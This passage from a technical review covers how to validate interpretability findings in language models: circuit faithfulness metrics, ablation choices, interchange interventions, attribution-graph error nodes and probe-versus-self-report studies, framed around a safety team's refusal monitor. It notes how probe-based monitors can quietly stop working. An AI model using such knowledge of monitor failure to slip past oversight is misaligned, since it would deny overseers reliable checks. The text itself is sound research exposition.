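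They also doubt the experiments. The MLP patch flipped only 4.2% of GPT-2's answers, which they regard as finding nothing. They also object that in a separate experiment on recalling facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so it may have learned only to return one answer. Makelov and colleagues argue that the MLP patch's effect is significant because a single component moved the model's preference by almost half, and three such components together would change the answer. They had also tested the name directions on new names and sentences.

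Wu and colleagues got similar numbers in their own runs, with 70% of answers flipped in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, and they also conclude that this MLP holds hardly any information about the names' positions. The two sides therefore mostly agree about where GPT-2 stores this information but disagree about what the MLP patch means. For the safety team, a patch that loses its effect when the disconnected part is removed is a warning sign, but it can be a false alarm. A conflict with the result of patching the whole component is a stronger warning, although two parts of a component could in principle cancel each other out.

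### Interpreting a positive or null result

Suppose that steering along the harmfulness direction, at strengths within the normal range of readings, changes refusals in order and by much more than random and rudeness vectors do. The team can then say that changing this quantity, at this layer and on this kind of request, changes refusals. It can't yet say that the model relies on the quantity in ordinary use. For that claim, mean ablation must also weaken refusals, and patches between natural requests must shift them as predicted, with the whole-component patch shifting them in the same direction. Even then, the model could have other representations of harm elsewhere. A claim about degree also needs a graded response, and covers only the strengths at which the team observed one.

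A null result supports only the claim that this particular edit had no effect larger than the experiment could detect. If the margin for refusing averages 3 and the 95% interval for the effect of ablation runs from −0.1 to 0.1, the team can rule out a change of more than about 3% of the margin. If the interval runs from −2 to 2, the change could be as large as two-thirds of the margin. The team should also show that the same code detects a large effect when one is expected, for example after patching in the entire residual stream at that token from a harmless request. Even then, the model may use the direction, because other parts of the network can compensate for the edit or hold a second copy of the information.

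A reading may remain useful even after a convincing test finds no sign that the model uses the direction being read, because the direction can still separate harmful requests from harmless ones. But it would be a riskier basis for a long-term monitor than a direction the model does use. Further training could change or erase it without affecting the model's behaviour, so ordinary behavioural tests would not reveal that the monitor had stopped working.

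## Scoring circuits

The experiments in the previous section mostly edit one direction or latent at a time. A claim about a circuit covers many parts of the network and the connections between them, called edges. If the safety team thinks that a few dozen attention heads make the model refuse harmful requests, the team can switch off everything else and measure how much of the refusal behaviour remains.

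### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let $F(M)$ be the full model's average score on a task and $F(C)$ its average score when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit $C$. Faithfulness is the share that remains:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{F(C)}{F(M)}.$$

The classic example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied GPT-2 small on the same task as Makelov and colleagues, in which the model has to name which of two people receives something. The circuit has 26 attention heads and covers 1.1% of all combinations of head and token position. Its score is the logit difference, which is the logit for the right name minus the logit for the other name. The full model averaged 3.56. The circuit averaged 0.46 less, or 3.10, which is 87% of the full model's score.

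The 87% covers only attention heads, because Wang and colleagues left all the MLPs running when they measured it. When they switched off every MLP after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task.

The ratio also assumes that a model with everything ablated would score zero. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, drop this assumption by subtracting the score of an empty circuit, $F(\emptyset)$, from both parts:

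$$f = \frac{F(C) - F(\emptyset)}{F(M) - F(\emptyset)}.$$

If the empty circuit scored 0.5, for example, the figures above would give 2.60/3.06, or 85%.

A faithful circuit can still leave out much of what the model uses. Suppose that a model contains two copies of the same mechanism and either is enough. A circuit with just one copy is perfectly faithful. Completeness requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when researchers remove any set of parts $K$ from both, so this gap must be small for every $K$ within the circuit:

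$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|.$$

If $K$ is the first copy, the circuit has nothing left while the model still works, and the large gap exposes the omission.

GPT-2 small has this kind of redundancy, with backup heads that take over when others fail. For the 26-head circuit, random choices of $K$ gave small gaps, but a search for the worst case found a gap of 3.09 (unrelated to the 3.10 above). A simpler circuit without the backup heads scored within 0.1 of the full model, so it was more faithful than the 26-head circuit. However, random removals more easily showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete.

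Minimality requires every part $v$ of the circuit to matter. Removing $v$ alone may change nothing if another part does the same job, so Wang and colleagues first removed a suitable set $K$ of other parts and then measured the further change from removing $v$. Removing each head in this way changed the margin by at least 1% of its original value.

### Ablations, averages and prompts

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) scored the same 26-head circuit in other reasonable ways. The original test replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names.

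| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% in one version |
| Use values from a single other sentence instead of averages | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position | Lower |
| Average over more sentences | Higher |
| Average each prompt's percentage | Much higher |

A score above 100% means that the ablated parts, on balance, pushed the model away from the right answer. Some combinations of choices gave scores below 0%.

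The order of averaging matters because some prompts have tiny margins. If the full model's margins on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 0.5, dividing the circuit's average margin by the model's gives 1.75/2.05, or 85%. Averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75% and 500%, gives 288%. Miller and colleagues found prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Even the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, so the average is a poor estimate of how well the circuit accounts for any one prompt. The circuit also scored higher when the sentence introduced the two people in one order than in the other.

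The value used to replace a head's output affects what the circuit has to explain. Replacing the output with an average over similar sentences keeps whatever those sentences share, such as the fact that the next word should be a name. Replacing it with zero removes that information too, so the circuit must also include the parts that work out that a name should come next.

Miller and colleagues showed that whether an edge belongs in a circuit can depend on the type of ablation. They studied a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a known program. One of its edges carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the edge counts as part of the circuit, but it doesn't count under patching from another input, which leaves the information intact. Three automatic discovery methods had appeared to make mistakes on this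 model and another, but all three recovered the circuits perfectly once the reference circuits were defined with the same kind of ablation the methods used. Reports of a faithfulness score should therefore state the ablation, the metric and the set of prompts.

### Circuits found in resampled data

Testing every edge separately is expensive, so discovery methods usually estimate each edge's effect from gradients, much as the intervention attribution does for latents. They average the estimates over prompts and keep the edges that score highest. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* tests how much the result depends on the sample of prompts. The researchers drew 100 bootstrap samples from each dataset, ran the whole procedure on each, and compared the resulting circuits by the Jaccard index:

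$$J = \frac{\text{edges in both circuits}}{\text{edges in at least one of them}}.$$

Averaged over three models and three tasks, the index was 0.56. For two circuits of equal size, that means about 72% of the edges in each also appear in the other. Rewording the prompts gave an index of 0.80.

Part of the variation comes from the model itself. In exact measurements of the effects of single edges in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean, while with gradient estimates it often exceeded the mean. Because a cut-off determines which edges are included, a slight change in an edge's average effect can move it into or out of the circuit.

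The researchers' choice of settings mattered even more. In one Llama model, two versions of the procedure found circuits of 10 and 28 edges for the same task. The overlap index of 0.086 implies that the two circuits shared only three edges. They still disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 20% and 19% of inputs.

These results may overstate the problem for good circuits. The circuits from the bootstrap samples disagreed with the full model on 44% of inputs on average, so many were poor accounts of the model. The index also counts every edge equally, so it could be low even when the circuits share a stable core. The paper tentatively suggests calling a circuit stable only if its average index is at least 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

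Better methods can reduce the variation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that a method called CEAP found circuits about as faithful as those from a leading gradient method, and at least as stable under resampling. It also found that different sentence templates for the same task activate distinct circuits. The safety team should therefore look for its refusal circuit separately in direct questions and in role-play requests before pooling the two kinds of prompt.

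### Hypothesis tests for circuits

A score of 87% doesn't show whether the missing 13% matters or whether other circuits would do as well. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the ideal of a circuit into three strict tests:

- **Equivalence:** on a random input, the circuit should be about as likely to outscore the model as the reverse, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points.
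- **Independence:** after the circuit's removal, the scores of what is left should be statistically independent of the full model's.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge should matter more than removing one from a random path that the researchers had added to the circuit.

The tests covered two circuits compiled from known programs and four that researchers had found in trained transformers. Of those four, the induction circuit continues repeated patterns, the docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in Python documentation, and the greater-than circuit completes "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

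| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Induction | Rejected | Passed | Passed |
| Docstring | Rejected | Rejected | Passed |
| Indirect object (Wang and colleagues) | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| Greater-than | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |

About 20% of the edges in the indirect-object circuit, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, could be removed without reducing faithfulness. This is consistent with the earlier minimality result, because Wang and colleagues tested whole heads and could remove other heads before testing each one.

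The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outscores the model and ignores the size of the difference, so even a circuit that scored only 0.01 below the model on every input would fail. Passing this test or the independence test means only that the data did not contradict the ideal, which is more likely with a small sample. Shi and colleagues did not study how often their tests miss a real defect.

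Shi and colleagues also found that the indirect-object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. For these two tasks, however, ablating the entire model with values from altered prompts did less damage than ablating the circuit alone. The effect disappeared with zero ablation. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge it.

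### When several circuits fit equally well

More data can reduce sampling error, but it can't distinguish between explanations that fit every input perfectly. This is the non-identifiability described earlier with the dead salmon. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) shows how large the problem can be in a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

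One study found 85 circuits that reproduced a network's answers perfectly. It then looked for logic gates, such as AND and OR, that matched the activations in each circuit, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. The study also started from two different algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network where each might be running. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 places altogether.

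Some of the 85 circuits may differ only by a part that does little, so there are probably fewer than 85 distinct explanations. Training a network on several tasks at once, up to four, reduced the number of explanations. But when Méloux and colleagues varied network size, none of the networks they trained had exactly one valid circuit interpretation. They acknowledge that large language models may behave differently, though they think someone would have to show why.

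Different circuits can get the same score, and how much this matters depends on what the circuit is used for. If a safety team wants to predict or change refusals, it can use any circuit that works on new requests. If it wants to claim that the model checks for harm before it checks for permission, a second circuit with the same score but the opposite order would undermine the claim.

### Interchange interventions

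Researchers can test whether a network follows a particular algorithm by swapping one of the algorithm's intermediate values between two inputs. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a hypothesis that a model adds numbers by carrying the one. In 17 + 25, the units add up to 12, so the algorithm carries 1 and gets 42. In 30 + 47, it carries 0. If the algorithm ran on 17 + 25 but used the carry from 30 + 47, it would answer 32. Researchers make the same swap in the part of the network's activation that supposedly holds the carry, and check whether the network also answers 32. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

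The network may not store the carry in separate neurons, so researchers first transform the activation $h$ with an invertible function $g$, called the alignment map. They then replace some entries of $g(h)$ with those from the other input and apply $g^{-1}$ to the result. In distributed alignment search (DAS), the standard method, $g$ is a rotation trained to maximize the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

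The definition does not require $g$ to be linear. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves the task. The proof's main assumptions are that different inputs always give different activations and that every answer is reachable from every layer. A flexible enough map can then identify the two inputs, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and produce an activation that makes the network give that answer, so the map carries out the algorithm and the network only outputs the result.

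The theorem doesn't guarantee that training can find such a map, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether it could. On the indirect-object task, nonlinear maps reached nearly perfect IIA on Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. In a smaller network designed to compare pairs of inputs, the maps reached over 80% before any training. For one algorithm, IIA stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of the maps they used. In practice, flexible maps can match many algorithms to an untrained network, but not always all of them.

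The usual reply is to restrict the map and report its capacity. Mechanistic Validity asks researchers to show how IIA changes as they constrain the map, down to a single direction, and to run the same maps on an untrained network. With invented numbers and a chance level of 0.50, a report might look like this:

| Alignment map | IIA, trained network | IIA, untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| One direction | 0.71 | 0.51 |
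| 16-dimensional linear subspace | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Small nonlinear map | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| Large nonlinear map | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The 0.93 is good evidence that training put the variable there, while the perfect score in the last row provides almost none. Similarly, in the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, linear maps came close to perfect IIA only once the model was fully trained, and their scores rose roughly as the model learned the task.

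A linear map assumes that the variable is stored linearly, so it will miss one that isn't. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how flexible the map should be, and researchers never settled the same question for probes. Linear maps can also give false positives, since Makelov and colleagues were able to train an effective direction in an MLP with random weights.

### What the benchmark found

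The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues built, compares methods on fixed tasks, models and pairs of inputs. To avoid rewarding a lucky choice of circuit size, it scores circuits of many sizes. If $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of a circuit with a share $k$ of the model's edges, one of its two main measures is

$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk,$$

where 0 is best. The other measure is the area under the faithfulness curve, which rewards circuits for raising performance.

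Random circuits had a CMD of about 0.7 (lower is better). The method with the best average score evaluates the gradient at several points between the original and the altered input. It scored between 0.01 and 0.04 on the indirect-object task in all four models, but 0.22 on hard science questions in Llama-3.1 8B. Exact patching of each edge was best in GPT-2 small, at 0.02, but scored 0.49 in Qwen-2.5. The researchers had to run it on fewer examples because it is slow, and testing edges one at a time can't show what happens when many are removed at once.

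Circuits with more than a tenth of the edges account for nine-tenths of the range of $k$. If faithfulness were 0 for circuits with less than 1% of the edges and 1 for all larger circuits, the CMD would be 0.01. A CMD close to zero therefore gives little information about very small circuits, which are the ones people can hope to understand.

The benchmark's other half compares ways of locating a variable. DAS generally did best, and SAE latents were no better than the plain entries of the activation. For the position of the right answer in easy science questions, average accuracy across the layers of Gemma-2 2B was 76% with DAS, 63% with plain entries and 54% with SAE latents. For the carry in addition, no method listed did better than 44% in Gemma-2 or 65% in Llama-3.1, even at the best layer. Either the methods failed to find the carry or these models don't add by carrying.

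*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports improvements from a later competition on the same benchmark. Combining several discovery methods worked particularly well for finding circuits, as did filtering out components with unstable effects. Methods with nonlinear functions did substantially better at locating variables. Given Sutter and colleagues' results, those gains need to be compared with results on untrained networks before they count as better knowledge of the model.

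### The unexplained part of an attribution graph

Anthropic's attribution graphs, introduced in 2025, trace how a model arrives at its answer to a single prompt. To build a graph, researchers replace the model's MLPs with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input, using a few active latents. The graph's edges show how strongly tokens and latents contribute to later latents and to the answer.

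The latents never reproduce the MLPs' output exactly. For each layer and token, the researchers therefore add an error node containing the difference:

$$e = \text{true MLP output} - \text{output predicted from the latents}.$$

A graph that includes error nodes and fixes the attention patterns and normalisation at their original values reproduces the model's answer exactly. This match is not evidence that the latents explain the answer, because the error nodes supply whatever is missing from the latents.

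Two scores measure how much the error nodes contribute, using the absolute size of each contribution. Suppose 70% of the input to the answer comes from latent A, 10% from latent B and 20% from an error node. Latent A gets 60% of its input from the prompt's tokens and 40% from another error node, while latent B gets all its input from the tokens.

The replacement score is the share of influence that can be followed from the tokens to the answer without starting at an error node. Here it is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.52, so the graph leaves 48% of the influence unexplained. The graph's completeness score (a different quantity from Wang and colleagues' completeness) asks how much of each node's direct input comes from tokens or latents, and weights nodes by their influence on the answer. With weights of 1 for the answer, 0.7 for A and 0.1 for B, it is

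$$\frac{1 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 1}{1 + 0.7 + 0.1} \approx 0.73.$$

The completeness score is higher because it counts partly explained steps, even when the path traced back from them ends in an error node. Longer chains of reasoning tend to widen the difference because each step can add error.

Neither score covers the fixed attention patterns. If the model refuses a request because one head attends to the word "poison", the graph can show what the head passed on but not why it attended to that word. Both scores could still be close to 1. The safety team would have to study that head separately. The team should also suppress the latents that the graph marks as important in the original model and check that the refusal weakens as the graph predicts.

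## Checking a reading against behaviour and self-reports

A reading can be repeatable and outperform every control, and editing what it measures can change the model's behaviour, but the reading can still be mislabelled. For example, steering along the safety team's harmfulness direction might raise refusals because the direction tracks a hostile tone rather than harmfulness. To justify the label, the team has to compare its readings with something it measured in another way.

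To test a reading of how harmful a request is, a study could check whether the model refuses more often when the reading is higher, whether the reading rises with the maximum prison sentence for the act described, or whether it agrees with people's ratings of severity. The study could also ask the model to rate the severity itself. None of these is a perfect measure of harm. Refusals depend on how developers trained the model as well as on the request, and prison sentences differ between countries for reasons unrelated to harm.

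An unreliable comparison measure also lowers the correlation. If one person's severity ratings have a reliability of 0.6, even a perfect reading would correlate with them at only 0.77. Averaging four people's ratings raises that maximum to 0.93.

A check on a reading is also weaker if the measure used for comparison shares the reading's errors. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used human ratings of behaviour as its main criterion, even though language models are much cheaper raters, because judges that also work only with text may have the same biases as the models they judge. It also used some model judges, but none rated a model from its own provider.

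### Agreement with the right state and not with others

A correlation with the right yardstick isn't enough if the reading correlates just as well with the wrong ones. Campbell and Fiske proposed in 1959 that researchers measure several traits by several methods and compare all the correlations. Suppose that the safety team has directions for harmfulness and rudeness, and that people rate the same requests for both. With invented numbers, the correlations might be:

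| | People, harm | People, rudeness | Direction, harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, rudeness | 0.20 | | |
| Direction, harm | 0.60 | 0.45 | |
| Direction, rudeness | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The harmfulness direction correlates at 0.60 with people's ratings of harm, which looks respectable on its own, but it correlates at 0.70 with the rudeness direction. People's ratings of harm and rudeness correlate at only 0.20. Each direction correlates more strongly with the other than with the ratings it is supposed to match, so both probably pick up something else, such as hostile wording or the length of the request.

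*EviDial* (2026), a paper on assessing depression, shows how much a general tendency to score high can contribute to correlations between measures. It compared nine symptoms under five protocols. Scores for the same symptom correlated at 0.74 across protocols, and scores for different symptoms correlated at 0.31 within a protocol. After subtracting each participant's average, these figures were 0.62 and −0.07. The correlation between different symptoms therefore came from some participants scoring higher on everything. The safety team can make a similar correction by standardising its readings and subtracting each request's average over several unrelated directions.

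### Political slant and voting records

Political scientists use a scale called DW-NOMINATE to place American lawmakers between −1 (most liberal) and 1 (most conservative) based on their votes. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, asked three models with about 7 billion parameters for a statement by each of 552 politicians from the 2019–2021 Congress. They fitted a ridge probe to each attention head's activations for half of the politicians, then used it to predict the scores of the other half.

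The best head in each model reached a rank correlation of 0.85 to 0.86 with the real scores. Nonlinear probes did no better overall. Probes trained on shuffled scores reached about 0.15, which is roughly what the best of 1,024 unrelated heads would reach by chance.

Much of the 0.85 could come from party membership alone. Suppose that the two parties are equal in size, that their scores don't overlap, and that the probe never confuses them. The overall rank correlation is then

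$$\rho = \tfrac{3}{4} + \tfrac{1}{4}\,\rho_{\text{within}},$$

where $\rho_{\text{within}}$ is the average rank correlation within a party. A probe that detected party and nothing else would reach 0.75, and an overall figure of 0.85 would need only 0.4 within parties. Anyone who wants to use such a probe to measure degrees of conservatism should therefore report the correlation within each party too.

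Kim and colleagues replaced each score with its cube, which keeps the order of the scores but changes the gaps between them. Rank correlations stayed at about 0.84, but the $R^2$ fell from about 0.8 to 0.6. The activations therefore fit the original spacing better than the cubed spacing. This is only modest support for an interval scale, because it compares the original spacing with a single alternative.

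The prompts contained little except a name, so the models might have memorised scores from their training data. To test this, Kim and colleagues applied the same probes, without retraining, to prompts about 400 news outlets. They compared the readings with slant scores from panels of one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning analyst. The rank correlations were 0.80 for Llama 2, 0.76 for Mistral and 0.72 for Vicuna, so the probes had detected more than a list of politicians' scores. However, these prompts also relied on a name, so the models could have drawn on each outlet's reputation. The researchers also applied the probes word by word to essays on subjects such as immigration. These readings looked sensible, but the researchers left a systematic test for later work.

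They then steered each model as it wrote essays on nine political issues. Ten people with a balance of political views rated a sample of the essays, and GPT-4o rated the rest. GPT-4o's ratings agreed closely with the human ratings (an intraclass correlation of 0.91). Steering strength correlated with the rated slant at 0.61 in Llama 2, 0.40 in Mistral and 0.38 in Vicuna. But steering towards the liberal end also made essays on gun control and climate change much longer. A direction that measured only slant would not obviously do this, so the readings may also follow the length or style of a text, which is worth checking.

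### Emotion directions and whose emotion they track

Sofroniew and colleagues compared their 171 emotion directions with a human study of how pleasant and how intense emotions are. For the 45 emotions in both sets, the first principal component of the directions correlated at 0.81 with pleasantness (valence), and the second at 0.66 with intensity (arousal). These correlations describe how the directions are arranged and don't measure how accurate a reading is on a particular text. The researchers did not find them surprising, and expected that a simple model of word meanings might give a similar arrangement.

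*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) repeated the analysis on two open models. The correlation with valence was 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B and 0.76 in Apertus-8B. For arousal, directions fitted to stories written by Gemma gave correlations more than twice as high as directions fitted to stories written by Apertus, whichever model the researchers probed. A low correlation with arousal may therefore reflect bland stories rather than a missing representation.

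Behaviour gave a more direct check on the readings. Sofroniew and colleagues listed 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between every pair of activities, in both orders, and used its choices to give each activity a chess-style Elo score. They also asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured how active each emotion direction was on the words describing the activity. The "blissful" reading correlated with the Elo scores at 0.71, and the "hostile" reading at −0.74.

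Selection alone can't explain correlations this high, even though the researchers highlighted these two readings out of 171. If all 171 readings were unrelated to the 64 scores, the largest correlation would typically be about 0.36. A more plausible explanation is that several groups of activities were plainly harmful. If the model rejects harmful activities, and words about fraud and violence raise the "hostile" reading, the correlation would be high even if the reading didn't track preferences among harmless activities. Correlations within each group would help to settle this.

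They also steered along 35 of the directions while the model read half of the activities. Steering with "blissful" raised the Elo scores of those activities by an average of 212 points, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across all 35 directions, the correlation in the first experiment was a good predictor of the steering effect (r = 0.85). The directions therefore affect the choices, although steering could also change how the model interprets an activity.

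A reading might track the right emotion but in the wrong person, such as the user instead of the assistant. On eight prompts where the user's mood should differ from the reply's, readings at the end of the user's message correlated at only 0.11 with readings just before the reply. The readings just before the reply predicted those on the reply better (0.87) than the readings on the user's message did (0.59). According to Sofroniew and colleagues, the directions represent whichever emotion is relevant to the current or upcoming words, not a lasting mood of the assistant.

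To look for a lasting mood, researchers trained a probe on dialogues in which a character hid an emotion or talked about something unrelated to it. On held-out dialogues, the probe picked the right emotion out of 15 in 39% to 83% of cases, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents its readings were very low, and the passages with the highest readings had little emotional content. The probe looked much better on the held-out dialogues than in this wider check.

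The name "valence" also covers several things. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) reviews three studies of valence in language models and notes that one emphasises how models express it in language, another how it relates to their preferences, and the third what role it plays in pursuing goals. A reading may pass a test against one of these and fail against another.

### Asking the model for a number

People often learn how someone feels by asking for a rating from 0 to 10, and AI developers have started to do the same with models when assessing their welfare. If such ratings were accurate, they would be an easy way to check probes. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) compared models' ratings with probe readings for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity.

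The experiment used eight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played the user. Sixty topics were everyday, such as planning a house move, and the other 40 were meant to bring out one of the states, for example a rejected job application to bring out sadness.

To fit the probes, the researchers had each model answer neutral questions under two opposing system prompts, such as one telling it to be happy and one telling it to be sad. Anthropic researchers used the same kind of contrast in 2025 to find "persona vectors", with which they monitor and control shifts in a model's character during training and deployment. The natural way to check a persona vector is to compare it with how strongly people see the trait in the model's later replies. For example, a vector for flattery should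 predict flattery and not ordinary politeness.

Martorell and Bianchi checked their probes in two ways that did not involve ratings. They steered replies towards each end of each scale, and a separate judge model identified the right reply in 63% to 97% of cases, depending on the model and the state. They also told the models mid-conversation to reply as happily, or as sadly, as possible, and removed the instruction before reading the probe. In all 32 combinations of model and state, the average reading was higher for replies written when the instruction was for the high end of the scale, and the difference was statistically significant in 31.

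After every turn, they asked the model to rate its state from 0 to 9 and answer with only the number. They asked this in a separate copy of the conversation, so that earlier questions could not influence later turns. Instead of recording one digit, they averaged all the digits, weighted by their probabilities:

$$\text{rating} = \sum_{i=0}^{9} i\,p_i.$$

A model that puts a probability of 0.7 on 5 and 0.3 on 6 therefore gets a rating of 5.3.

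They read each probe over the reply before the question, and again at the token where the model was about to give its number. Before the question, the probe and the rating had a significant positive association in 13 of the 32 combinations, and in those the probe explained an average of 2.0% of the rating's variance. After the question, the association was significant and positive in 19 combinations, and the average was 13.6%. Including only the significant cases inflates both averages, but the gap remains across all 32 combinations, where the probe explained 1.0% of the variance before the question and 8.4% after.

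The first reading came from a whole reply and the second from a single token. That didn't account for the difference between their results, because a reading at the same kind of token after the user's real next message explained only 0.5%.

Over ten turns, ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus went up on average while the probe readings went down. Both went up only for impulsivity.

### What the question does to the reading

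The rating question moved the probe reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with the reading after the user's real next message. It also largely erased the ranking of conversations by probe reading, which an equal shift in every conversation would have preserved. Readings after the rating question and after the real message had a median correlation of only 0.12, although both followed the same conversation, compared with 0.50 for readings at the start of two consecutive replies.

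A question about the length of the previous reply moved the probes by 3.1 standard deviations, as much as a question about the model's feelings did, so the shift does not show that asking a model about its feelings changes them. The cause may be the format of the questions more than their subject, since all of them called for a number and nothing else. The "interest" probe moved most, towards boredom. The system prompt for boredom had included an instruction to keep replies minimal, so the probe may have responded to the very short answer that was coming.

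The ratings weren't specific to the state in the question either. The rating was most strongly associated with its own probe in only 9 of the 32 combinations, and random matching would give 8. In Llama 8B, an increase of one standard deviation in the interest probe was associated with a change of 0.77 standard deviations in the wellbeing rating, compared with 0.10 for the wellbeing probe. The average strength of association favoured the right probe only slightly more than random matching would.

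### Do the ratings fail, or the probes?

A low correlation between two measures doesn't show which one is wrong. Two measures of the same state can correlate weakly because both are noisy. If each had a reliability of 0.5, they would correlate at about 0.5. If one measure explains 2.0% of the variance in the other, they correlate at about 0.14. For noise alone to produce that, both reliabilities would have to be about 0.14, which seems too low for probes that separated happy from sad replies so clearly.

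The ratings also have faults that don't depend on the probes. Ratings of the four states were correlated with each other (0.23 on average), although the probe readings after the question were almost uncorrelated (0.02). Campbell and Fiske warned about this pattern, in which the measurement method contributes more to the scores than the trait does. The models' ratings of themselves were also associated almost as strongly with their ratings of the user as with their ratings of "the assistant". For focus, the association with ratings of the user was stronger.

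Steering gives the clearest evidence about where the ratings come from. Steering along a probe's direction throughout the conversation moved the rating in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations and in the opposite direction in two. In Llama 3B, steering only during the reply before the question moved the probe reading by 9 to 16 standard deviations but changed the rating by at most 0.05 points. Steering from the question onwards produced most or all of the effect of steering throughout. The rating in that model seems to depend on what happens while the model reads and answers the question, and hardly at all on the state the question asks about.

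The probes may measure tone of voice rather than any state behind it, because both validation tests checked how replies sounded. For impulsivity, the judge model's success did not increase with steering strength in two of the models, which suggests that the impulsivity probes in those models are weak. The reading after the question comes from the same activations that produce the model's numerical answer, so part of the 13.6% may be the model's representation of the digit it is about to write.

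The study is mainly evidence against the ratings. Even if the probes measure nothing deeper than tone, a model's rating of its present state should have some relation to the tone of the reply it has just written, and asking about that reply directly strengthened the association only slightly. But the disagreement can't show that the probes are right about how a model "feels", because there is no agreed outcome to check them against. The result may also not hold for other wordings, for models that reason before they answer or for much larger models, although within the Llama and Gemma families, larger models did not give ratings that were more specific to the right probe.

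### Belief stability and resistance to pressure

A model can be equally confident in two statements but abandon one more easily than the other. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) gives the example of a model that is equally sure that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. This makes its belief about Oslo more fragile than its belief about Paris.

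Their measure starts with a probe that gives every statement a probability of being true, false or neither. If "true" is the most likely of the three, the statement counts as a belief $P$. The set $X$ contains all the beliefs and also the statements that the probe puts under "neither", so it leaves out only what the model rejects. Stability is the share of other statements in $X$ that leave the belief standing:

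$$\gamma(P) = \frac{\text{number of } x \text{ in } X \text{, other than } P\text{, with } \Pr(P \mid x) > t}{\text{number of statements in } X \text{ other than } P}.$$

The estimate of $\Pr(P \mid x)$ comes from running the sentence "Given $x$, $P$" through the model and applying a second probe to its activations. The threshold $t$ is the lowest probability of "true" among all the model's beliefs. If $\Pr(P \mid x)$ stays above $t$ for 170 of 200 statements $x$, the stability of $P$ is 0.85. One borderline statement therefore sets the threshold for a whole subject, and a slightly different list of statements could change every score.

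Dies and colleagues applied the measure to 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, using statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. They first tested whether stability measured anything beyond confidence by fitting a flexible curve that predicted a belief's stability from its probability. The median held-out $R^2$ was 0.46 for cities, 0.39 for medicines and 0.47 for words, which left more than half of the variation unexplained.

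When the researchers compared pairs of models, the leftover parts were positively correlated in 99% of cases, with median correlations between 0.23 and 0.31, which suggests they were not just noise. The same statements thus tended to be unusually stable or fragile across models. Dies and colleagues caution that they used the same statements and the same kind of probe for every model. An awkwardly worded statement might produce low scores in every model because the probe handles it poorly, and the models would then agree for a reason unrelated to their beliefs.

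Behaviour offers a check outside the probing procedure. The researchers formed pairs of beliefs with similar probabilities and different stabilities. They asked the model whether each was true, challenged its answer three times, and recorded the probability $u_k$ of its original answer after each challenge. The movement of a belief is the average size of the changes:

$$M = \frac{|u_1 - u_0| + |u_2 - u_1| + |u_3 - u_2|}{3}.$$

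If the probability goes from 0.9 to 0.7, up to 0.8 and then down to 0.6, the movement $M$ is 0.17. Increases and decreases count equally, so $M$ measures how much the probability fluctuates, not how often the model gives in.

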